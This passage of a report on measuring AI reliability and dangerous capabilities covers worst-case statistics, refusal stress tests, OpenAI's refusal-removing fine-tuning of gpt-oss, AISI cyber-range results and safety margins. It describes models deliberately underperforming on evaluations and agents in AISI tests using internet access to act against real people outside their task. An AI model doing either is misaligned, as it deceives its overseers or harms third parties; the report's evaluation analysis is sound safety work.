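safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those tasks)

An agent that commits minor violations in 20 per cent of tasks scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95, the same as an agent that commits the most serious violations in 5 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.05 × 1). The formula treats a serious violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, and most database owners would disagree. No choice of weights avoids the problem entirely, because in any weighted average enough small harms count as much as a large one. Rabanser and colleagues also report the violation rate and severity separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability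 score so that good results elsewhere can't hide poor safety.

### What a given number of runs can show

An evaluator who reports "no failures observed" tells readers very little unless they also give the number of runs. If an agent fails 1 per cent of the time, only about 10 per cent of ten-run tests will include a failure, but nearly every thousand-run test will. The worst case reported for the same agent can therefore be a success or a failure, depending on how many times it was run.

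A clean test can still support a definite claim. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Completing 300 runs without a failure puts an agent's failure rate below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but does not rule out rarer failures. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a failure. If it handles 100,000 requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. An evaluator would need roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

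The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent behaves like agent A. As with NIST's generalised accuracy, the repeat attempts add no information, so the upper limit on the share of tasks the agent can't do is about 10 per cent rather than 1 per cent. More runs of the same tasks help only with measuring random failure.

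When the outcome is a quantity, such as accuracy on a batch of records or the time taken to answer an emergency call, engineers can use a tolerance limit, which is a value that a stated share of all future results will meet, with a stated confidence. The simplest version is the worst result in a random sample. The chance that a random sample of n batches includes none of the worst 5 per cent of all batches is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 59. If the lowest accuracy in 59 randomly chosen batches is 91 per cent, an evaluator can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of all batches will reach 91 per cent.

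For a claim about 99 per cent of batches, the evaluator would need 299 batches. An evaluator who worries that one freak batch will decide the result can use the second-lowest accuracy instead, but must choose this before seeing the data and would need 93 batches for the original claim. Neither method limits how bad the remaining batches could be. Even with a tolerance limit of 91 per cent, accuracy could be zero in one batch out of 50.

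Testing alone can't demonstrate failure rates as low as some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of flying. Aircraft engineers instead study how individual parts fail and calculate how often several would fail at once.

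That calculation works poorly for AI systems. If two independent checkers each miss 1 per cent of errors, together they will miss one error in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, the combined rate is still 1 per cent. An evaluator would have to test the two checkers together, which again requires very many runs.

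### Reliability and accuracy in tests of agents

The Princeton group has made the broadest attempt so far to measure these properties in AI agents. Its comment to NIST covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It uses twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

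The researchers used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They also had a language model reword each task in five ways, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of dates and database fields.

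Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and several that handled broken tools well did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, so their confidence would be a poor guide to when a person should step in. Safety improved more clearly, with the most recent models breaking far fewer rules on τ-bench. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

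The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is plausible, but it depends partly on how the researchers built the scores. They measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Agent A would score a perfect 1 and agent B would score 0.64, but an agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Readers therefore have to look at consistency alongside accuracy. Pass^k avoids this problem because it is zero for an agent that never succeeds.

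The overall score is also limited because most models were already close to the maximum on robustness to broken tools and changed formats, so those metrics had little room to rise. The comparison is more convincing for individual metrics that were low and stayed low, such as consistency of outcomes.

Five runs per task are enough to compare averages but too few to measure worst cases. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task could still have a failure rate of up to about 45 per cent on it. So few runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. By the published formula, agent B would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks with one harness each and relied on a language model to judge safety. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, so agents may be less reliable in ordinary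 use.

They answer one general objection, that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is also consistent, but current models are some way from always being right on realistic tasks. Until they are, two models with the same accuracy can fail as differently as agents A and B do.

### Repeated tests of refusals

Refusing harmful requests is also part of a chatbot's job, and evaluators often test it by asking each question only once or a few times. To find out what this misses, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models about 90 prompts on safety and security, first three times each and then 100 times each, with the randomness setting at zero. A language model judged every answer.

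With three attempts, all four models looked fairly safe, with average scores from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 attempts, every model had fewer prompts with no failures. This drop is partly due to arithmetic. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time on every prompt would have no failures on 97 per cent of prompts after three attempts, but on only 37 per cent after 100. A report that gives the share of prompts with no failures also has to give the number of attempts.

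The more useful finding concerns the definition of failure. Broadwater compared Gemma 3N E4B, a small model from Google, with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using the same 9,000 answers from each but three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| A harmful answer, or not refusing | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
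| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often failed to refuse but almost never produced gibberish, while GPT-OSS had the opposite problem. A company mainly worried about harmful advice and one mainly worried about confusing its customers would be right to reach different conclusions about how much better GPT-OSS is.

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) applied the same method to about 225 prompts and the same four models. The paper reports that failure rates rose with the number of attempts, and concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk. But short tests do not underestimate the average failure rate. If a model fails 5 per cent of the time, the measured rate will average 5 per cent whether each prompt is run three times or 100 times. More attempts do, however,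 raise the share of prompts with at least one failure. Short tests are also less precise, and they can't show which prompts are unstable. The claim in the first paper is more careful, and is only that the estimates shift and then settle.

The papers also differ on the effect of randomness. In the companion paper, failures became more common as the randomness setting went up. In the other, the failure rate changed little for three of the models and fell for GPT-OSS, from about 8 to 3 per cent. Because one researcher wrote both papers using the same method, their points of agreement are not independent confirmation. None of the four models is a leading one today, so the percentages are useful mainly as evidence that the method can separate models that look alike in a short test.

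Both papers report that estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 attempts per prompt. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but a prompt with no failures in 50 attempts could still have a failure rate of about 6 per cent. Broadwater warns in the first paper that repeated answers from one service may not be fully independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger than that calculated from the formulas.

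### Whether worst cases mislead

People who use a system every day may learn little from its worst case. Agent A has a worst-task score of zero and is still very useful for 90 tasks out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate a tool that is wrong a tenth of the time, but the same error rate may be unacceptable if the tool changes a live database without review. For a brainstorming tool, variation between runs is desirable. Worst-case figures therefore matter most when nobody checks the output before it takes effect.

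A more serious objection is that worst-case reporting can reward shallow testing. If two developers have identical agents that fail 1 per cent of the time, one that runs ten tests will probably report no failures, while one that runs 1,000 will report about ten. A customer comparing their worst results would then favour the developer that tested less.

The customer can avoid this by comparing upper limits on the failure rate. Ten runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten failures in 1,000 runs exclude rates above about 1.7 per cent. The careful developer does much better by this measure, as it should. The upper limit is less useful for failures so severe that even one is unacceptable. For those, the evaluator has to report what happened as well as how often.

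Worst-case figures are also hard to compare. One laboratory's pass^8 can't be compared with another's pass^4, and a worst case over three wordings is naturally better than one over 30. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, uses invented data to show how much the choice of summary can matter. Of three models that write software, the first has the best score in a single run but the lowest average over 100 runs. The second and third have almost the same average, but the third varies about twice as much from run to run and looks best if the evaluator reports only the best of ten runs.

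Ortin proposes reporting the distribution of results. For each system, the evaluator gives the average, the variation between runs, and a confidence interval for the average. The evaluator sets a target width for the interval and keeps adding runs until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. For pass-or-fail results, Ortin recommends the Wilson interval, because the textbook formula is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. After ten runs without a failure, for example, it would give a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty.

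This is better than a single number, but it can miss the failures that worst-case reporting is supposed to reveal. With a target width of ten percentage points, which Ortin uses as an illustration, the procedure could stop after 35 clean runs. About 97 per cent of such tests would miss a one-in-a-thousand failure. An average and a measure of variation also can't distinguish an agent whose failures are all trivial from one that occasionally destroys data. If rare failures matter, the evaluator should choose the number of runs based on the failure rate the test has to rule out.

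A fuller report would give the number of successes and attempts for every task, wording and group of users, and the severity of each failure. Princeton University's comment asks NIST to recommend something close to this. With these figures, readers could calculate pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts, or find the group with the worst results. Laboratories with different preferences could compare results without repeating the tests.

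However, anyone who can choose among dozens of summaries after testing can usually find a flattering one. The evaluator therefore still needs to name the main figure before testing and choose one that fits the use. For an agent that repeats a job unattended, pass^k is a sensible choice. For a system that serves ten hospitals, the main figure should be a worst-group score, with enough records from each hospital. Where a single failure could be disastrous, it should be the upper limit on the rate of severe failures.

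Developers will also try to improve whichever figure evaluators choose. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a developer could raise its reliability scores without fixing the underlying problems. One way would presumably be to train on the particular rewordings in the test. They recommend benchmarks that generate new wordings, field names and faults each time. A new set may be easier or harder than the last, so the evaluator would need to run an older model on it as well before concluding that a newer one had improved.

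## Worst-case reporting when the danger is high capability

When an evaluator tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the worst case is the strongest performance that anyone could get out of it. The lowest score over many runs is a cautious figure for a system that sorts medical records, but here it would understate the danger.

The reversal also changes what a test can prove. If a model breaks into a simulated network even once, the evaluator has established a lower bound on its ability. A developer who wants to call the model safe needs an upper bound, meaning a level of performance that nobody will be able to get the model to exceed. A hundred failed attempts do not establish one, because the limit they place on the model's success rate, about 3 per cent by the 3/n rule, applies only to the harness, prompts and budget that the evaluator used.

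### Whether the reversal breaks the comparison with aviation

One reader commenting on Apollo Research's essay saw an essential difference between aviation and testing AI for dangerous abilities. Aircraft engineers want to guarantee that a plane can safely fly a given distance. They don't need to find a distance it could never exceed under any circumstances, which is closer to what evaluators of dangerous abilities want.

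The objection is right about aircraft, but other fields do set upper bounds. To find the most lead a contaminated soil could release, a chemist can dissolve a sample in strong acid. She can also add a known amount of lead and check how much her method recovers. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the acid, because no known procedure draws out everything a model can do. Their nearest equivalent to the recovery check is to test a model with a planted skill, as in a proficiency test.

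Safes are a closer parallel. Laboratories rate them by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with a stated set of tools, and a 30-minute rating does not mean nobody could ever get in. An AI evaluator could hope to support a similarly limited claim about a stated attacker with stated means.

Another reader thought that evaluators could mostly do without upper bounds for now, because one frightening demonstration may be enough to make governments act. Apollo's side answered that people will treat "we ran all the tests and found nothing" as evidence of safety even if the evaluator warns them not to, especially when a release depends on the result. That answer seems right to the extent that tests decide releases, because a lower bound can be enough to stop a release but can't justify one.

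### OpenAI's attempt to find a ceiling

In practice, evaluators approach the upper bound from below by strengthening their elicitation, allowing more attempts and compute, or giving the model to experts. They then check whether the score keeps rising.

OpenAI tried most of this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it, and OpenAI can't recall it if someone finds a dangerous use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the researchers tried to make the larger version as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

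The first step was further training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model beat the rough baseline for human experts, so the released model's score did not measure its knowledge.

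The team then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused requests and could browse the web. It scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The hacking version improved only slightly on the professional challenges, within the margin of error, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the threshold in its safety framework for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. Wallace and colleagues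 concluded that gpt-oss was also below "High" and added little to the risk from open models already available.

#### How good a ceiling it is

The study is much better evidence than a test of the released model would have been, but its conclusion depends on several steps that could fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their harness was simple, and they did not put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The hacking version mostly failed through general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early. A better harness might fix these, so the hacking result is probably further below the model's maximum capability than the biology result is.

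They also estimated, by extrapolating from their data, that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set at least once. An attacker working offline on a copy of some software might make that many attempts, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice.

The comparison with other open models is cautious. Those models did not get the same training for dangerous capabilities, so gpt-oss looks like a bigger advance than it was. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter.

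The comparison with o3 is harder for an outsider to judge. METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR thought that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent ones. Its remaining concern was the internal thresholds for biology, which OpenAI said it had fixed in advance but did not reveal or explain. A result below o3's is reassuring only if o3 itself was safely below the threshold. Nobody outside the company could check this, and o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests.

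METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI allowed only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. OpenAI also asked METR to remove one passage from its account because the passage referred to a confidential draft. METR removed it and says that its conclusions did not change.

### How the computing budget moves the result

An agent reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually cap the number it may use. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how much this cap affects results. One of its hacking tests uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped the same test at 10 million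 tokens would have accurately reported that every model failed.

AISI and the security company Irregular found the same effect in other tasks. In their joint study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. There, a 25-fold increase in budget adds 25 points, or about 5.4 per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a 1.25-billion-token run might cost between $250 and $1,500. That would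 be expensive for an evaluator who has to repeat it for hundreds of tasks, but a criminal trying to break into one company could afford it.

Nobody knows how far the pattern continues. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program to see whether it crashes. This fits the OpenAI study, in which taking the most common of many answers did not raise the biology scores. It also means evaluators can't assume that a budget large enough for one kind of test is large enough for another.

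Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. A test with a budget that was generous for one generation of models can therefore miss most of what the next generation can do.

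This conflicts with reproducibility. Laboratories need a common harness and a fixed budget to compare results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute deliberately kept the 2.5 million cap so that scores would remain comparable over the years, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. One score can't serve both purposes, so an evaluator who has to inform a decision about danger needs a second set of runs with whatever harness and budget work best, and should plot the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows.

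Irregular suggests another stopping point, the budget at which cost per success is lowest. Cost per success is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, so ten attempts at $10 each with two successes would give $50. It usually falls as the budget rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs with little chance of succeeding. A cost-conscious attacker would stop at the lowest point, but a government that badly wanted access to one network might spend far more.

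### Different versions of one model

AISI first ran The Last Ones on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten runs, the first time any model had done so, and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. Its progress was still improving at the 100 million token limit. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed the attack in six of ten runs.

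Ten runs are too few for this difference alone to be strong evidence that the newer version is more capable. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their scores would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, and the earlier version had never completed it. Epoch AI describes the April version of the model as much stronger than an early one, and attributes some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview to people having seen results for the early version.

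Cooling Tower also shows how easily readers can mistake a failure for a limit on capability. It simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, so the first failure might have suggested that the model could not attack such equipment. AISI warned against that reading because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, which left its ability to attack the rest untested. Within weeks, the newer version of the model finished the whole attack.

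AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. It did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI designed the test and still badly misjudged what models would be able to do within months, so an expert's opinion that a task is out of reach is a weak substitute for an upper bound on capability.

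The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The result can understate the models' ability, since they might do better on that network with better tools, larger budgets or a human guide. But it can also overstate the danger to a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons why the test was easier than a real attack: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

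Full elicitation can also be dangerous in itself. AISI used to give agents internet access in some hacking tests because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, agents used that access to take sustained action against real people outside the task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring it introduced before resuming most of its work. These precautions are sensible, but an agent with restricted internet access may perform worse in tests than it would for a criminal who gave it full access.

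### What novices achieved in a laboratory

High scores on biology tests do not show how much a model would help someone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks modeled on the laboratory process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters off.

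Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40 and 19 per cent respectively. With so few successes, the experiment had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the models did not help.

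After the experiment had ended, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An honest summary could say that language models made no significant difference, that they probably helped a little, or that they might have more than doubled the success rate. Most readers would want the middle estimate for an ordinary product, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release should pay more attention to the upper bound of 2.62.

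The interval for the core tasks alone also happens to end at 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without a language model, the experiment could not rule out that about 17 per cent (6.6 × 2.62) would succeed with one, or roughly one in six instead of one in 15.

Even 2.62 is not a worst case. It allows for chance, but it applies only to novices like these using the models of that time. All the participants with language models had received only four hours of general training in using them, and about 40 per cent never uploaded an image for analysis. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences for one of the tasks, and newer specialised tools may make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

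Other features of the experiment made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. A critic who adjusts the result upward for better users and newer models should also adjust it downward for these advantages, although no formula exists for either adjustment.

### Models that hold back

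All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. An early paper by the AI Security Institute raised the concern that someone might one day manipulate an AI system to fail particular tests. A model might also learn during training to avoid high scores on dangerous tasks, without anyone intending it.

A model that recognises a test can still show its full capability. It can, for example, know that a hacking challenge is artificial and still solve it. But if the model responds by doing less than it could, its score will understate its capability. More runs won't reveal this, because they will all be biased downwards, and the narrow confidence interval around the average will make the low score look well established.

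Evaluators have partial remedies. Charnock and colleagues point out that access to a model's written reasoning can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit. Evaluators can also train the model further on similar tasks and reward correct answers, which may recover a skill it has but isn't using. An odd pattern, such as failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, would be a reason to look more closely. However, a model's written reasoning may omit what drives its behaviour, and further training may teach it a new skill instead of recovering one it already had. If several of these methods leave the score unchanged, the evaluator has better grounds for trusting that result, but not proof.

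### Whether the assumptions describe a real attacker

Each step toward the upper bound makes the imagined attacker stronger. The evaluator may end up testing for someone with expert knowledge, a model without safeguards, millions of dollars for computing, specially collected data and an undefended target. One can fairly object that no such person exists, or that anyone with those resources could hire human experts and would have little use for the model. A bound based on this attacker might block a useful release without preventing any harm.

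The OpenAI study is open to this objection. For biology, OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, yet Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could run large-scale training and assemble datasets they thought a novice probably could not. The combination makes more sense if a skilled group could retrain an open model once and publish the result for thousands of novices to use. METR gives a more innocent example, in which a biology start-up retrains the model for its own work and releases it. But OpenAI had excluded actors with more resources than its assumed attacker from the review, so it did not ask METR whether such a release would be dangerous.

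Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew a similar distinction about the Zero Energy result. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still urged organisations to improve their defences, partly because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

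A good answer to the objection is to name the threat before choosing the assumptions. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to start from a specific path to harm and simulate the people involved. If the concern is an inexperienced user, for example, the prompts should reflect that inexperience and could come from recordings of such users. Three threats might lead to three quite different tests:

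| Named threat | Model | Users and resources |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with a public chatbot | Safeguards on, along with widely known ways around them | Untrained people, ordinary tools, a few weeks |
| A criminal group with an open model | Refusals removed, some further training | Competent hackers, common tools, thousands of dollars |
| A state agency with a stolen model | No safeguards, extensive further training | Experts, custom tools, no practical limit on computing |

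If a model passed the first test and failed the third, a regulator could reasonably allow its release as a chatbot but require strong protection against theft. An unexplained worst-case score would not give the regulator enough information to make that distinction. Pessimistic assumptions are still appropriate within each row, as long as one attacker, or several people who might plausibly help each other, could meet all of them at once.

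A developer who chooses the threat can lower the bound by assuming a poorer or less patient attacker, even if the calculation is correct. It is therefore safer for someone other than the developer to set the threat, and to do so before testing. One participant in the discussion of Apollo's essay suggested reporting how much compute the evaluator used to try to make the model misbehave, and by which method. Readers could then compare that amount with what they think an attacker could obtain, though an undiscovered method might need far less.

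What an attacker can afford also changes quickly. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator who assumed that a criminal group could spend $200 per attempt would have concluded that the group could afford a typical successful run only with GPT-6.2 Astra.

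## How safety margins are set, and when they mean something

An evaluator who has found the worst result under realistic assumptions still has to decide how close to the limit that result may come. Other fields have established margins. Aircraft designers make wings strong enough to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load they expect. Toxicologists often allow people a hundredth of the daily dose that did no harm to animals. A laboratory that checks drinking water may fail a sample that measures just under the legal limit, because its instruments are imperfect.

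These safety margins protect against different problems. The water laboratory allows for error in its own measurement, the aircraft designer mainly for variation in loads and materials, and the toxicologist for not knowing how people will react. A margin sized for one problem has no particular meaning for another.

### Error in the measurement

Suppose a laboratory's reading falls exactly on a legal limit. If its errors are equally likely in either direction, there is a 50 per cent chance that the true value is over the limit. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) describe how a laboratory can reduce this risk by moving its pass mark away from the limit. The strip between the pass mark and the limit is the guard band. Its width is often a multiple of U, the margin of error that covers the true value about 95 per cent of the time:

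| Width of guard band | Highest chance of passing an item that breaks the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.83 × U | 5% |
| U | 2.5% |
| 1.5 × U | 0.16% |
| 3 × U | Less than one in a million |

The same method works for an AI test. Suppose a regulator lets a chatbot give unsafe answers to at most 5 per cent of a defined class of requests, and an evaluator tries 1,000 requests drawn at random from that class. If p is the share of unsafe answers, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is approximately

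p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

With 30 unsafe answers, the upper bound is 3.9 per cent and the chatbot passes. With 42, the bound is 5.2 per cent and the chatbot fails, even though the measured rate of 4.2 per cent is under the 5 per cent limit. The highest count that passes is 39, so the guard band runs from 3.9 to 5 per cent.

The developer could fairly object to failing with 42, since the chance that the true rate exceeds 5 per cent is only about one in ten. ILAC's guidelines allow a "conditional pass" for results inside the guard band. The developer could also pay for more testing. With 10,000 requests, the guard band shrinks to about a third of a percentage point, and a measured rate of 4.2 per cent would pass easily.

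The guard band's side of the limit depends on which mistake is worse. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 kilometres an hour, the police should issue a ticket only when the radar reads 107 or above. This guard band protects the driver from a false accusation, whereas the chatbot's guard band protects the public from a false pass, and the developer bears the risk of a false fail.

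According to ILAC, the laboratory and its customer should agree on the decision rule before testing begins, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one. Where no law or standard prescribes a rule, the customer chooses it and accepts the risk of a wrong verdict. This is reasonable for a factory that sends its own gauges for checking. But the customer for an AI evaluation is often the developer, and other people would suffer from a false pass, so a regulator should set the rule.

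A guard band covers only the errors included in its calculation. If the chatbot's unsafe rate also varies between reasonable wordings of the requests, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the upper bound for 30 unsafe answers rises from 3.9 to 5.6 per cent and the chatbot fails instead of passing. Even the wider band wouldn't cover capabilities that the test failed to elicit from the model.

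The calculation also assumes the 5 per cent limit. JCGM treats limits as fixed, but notes that the consequences of a wrong decision can be hard to assess in food safety and environmental protection. As long as readers understand that the limit is assumed, the guard band can be used unchanged in AI evaluation. An evaluator needs only a result, an honest estimate of its uncertainty and a limit that somebody else has justified.

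### Variation in loads and materials

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines an aircraft's limit load as the maximum load expected in service. For large aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires designers to multiply this load by 1.5 unless another rule applies. If the worst expected gust would put 100 kilonewtons on a wing fitting, the fitting has to withstand 150.

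Designers can't use average strength in this calculation, because some pieces of metal are weaker than others. The rules instead require a tolerance limit, which is a strength that a given share of the material will reach, with a stated level of confidence. If losing one part would mean losing the whole component, the 2010 rules for smaller aeroplanes in the Code of Federal Regulations set that share at 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Where neighbouring parts would take over the load, the current rules for large aeroplanes in the eCFR accept 90 per cent.

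The factor of 1.5 is therefore applied on top of pessimistic values for both load and strength. A builder who takes a typical strength from a supplier's catalogue has already used up part of the margin. Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, a guide for people who build their own aircraft, warns that many catalogues list typical values. It adds that builders might use a factor of 2.0 for composites.

The 1.5 safety factor for aeroplanes was not derived from a target rate of wing failure. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) describes how designers in the 1920s worked from set loads for three flight attitudes and spread them over the wing without considering aerodynamics. Schmid's review of the later history for the US Air Force covers the factors of 1.5 for aeroplanes, 1.4 for crewed spacecraft and 1.25 for missiles. In the full report,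 Muller and Schmid found that engineers tended to challenge the factors as an obstacle to efficient design, yet avoided any change that might undermine confidence in future aircraft. They expected some factor would still be needed because the existing one still covered many contingencies.

Whether a safety factor of 1.5 is generous depends on how much loads and strengths vary. Larsen and Raju explain in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* that probabilistic methods predict failures where the distribution of loads overlaps the distribution of strengths. Suppose the average load on a part is 100 and its average strength is 150. If both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the load will exceed the strength about once in 5,000 cases. If both standard deviations are 22.4 instead, the load will exceed the strength about once in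 18 cases, although the ratio between the averages is still 1.5.

The factors therefore come with conditions. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) requires well-defined loads, standard manufacturing controls, and test hardware that represents the flight hardware as closely as is practical. Engineers have to document any difference between the test and flight hardware and get it approved. AI evaluators would struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody can list everything users will ask of a general-purpose model. The condition on test hardware is easier to meet, provided the evaluator tests the same version, harness and safeguards that customers will use.

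Sometimes the safety factor depends on how likely a failure is. If an aircraft relies on an automatic system to reduce the load on its wings and that system fails, the structure has to withstand the remaining loads multiplied by a factor based on the probability of that failure, according to the rule as reprinted by CustomsMobile. An AI developer could likewise require more of the model itself if the filter in front of it often fails. The developer would first have to know how often the filter fails against people trying to defeat it, and that rate changes whenever someone publishes a new way around it.

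### Ignorance about harm

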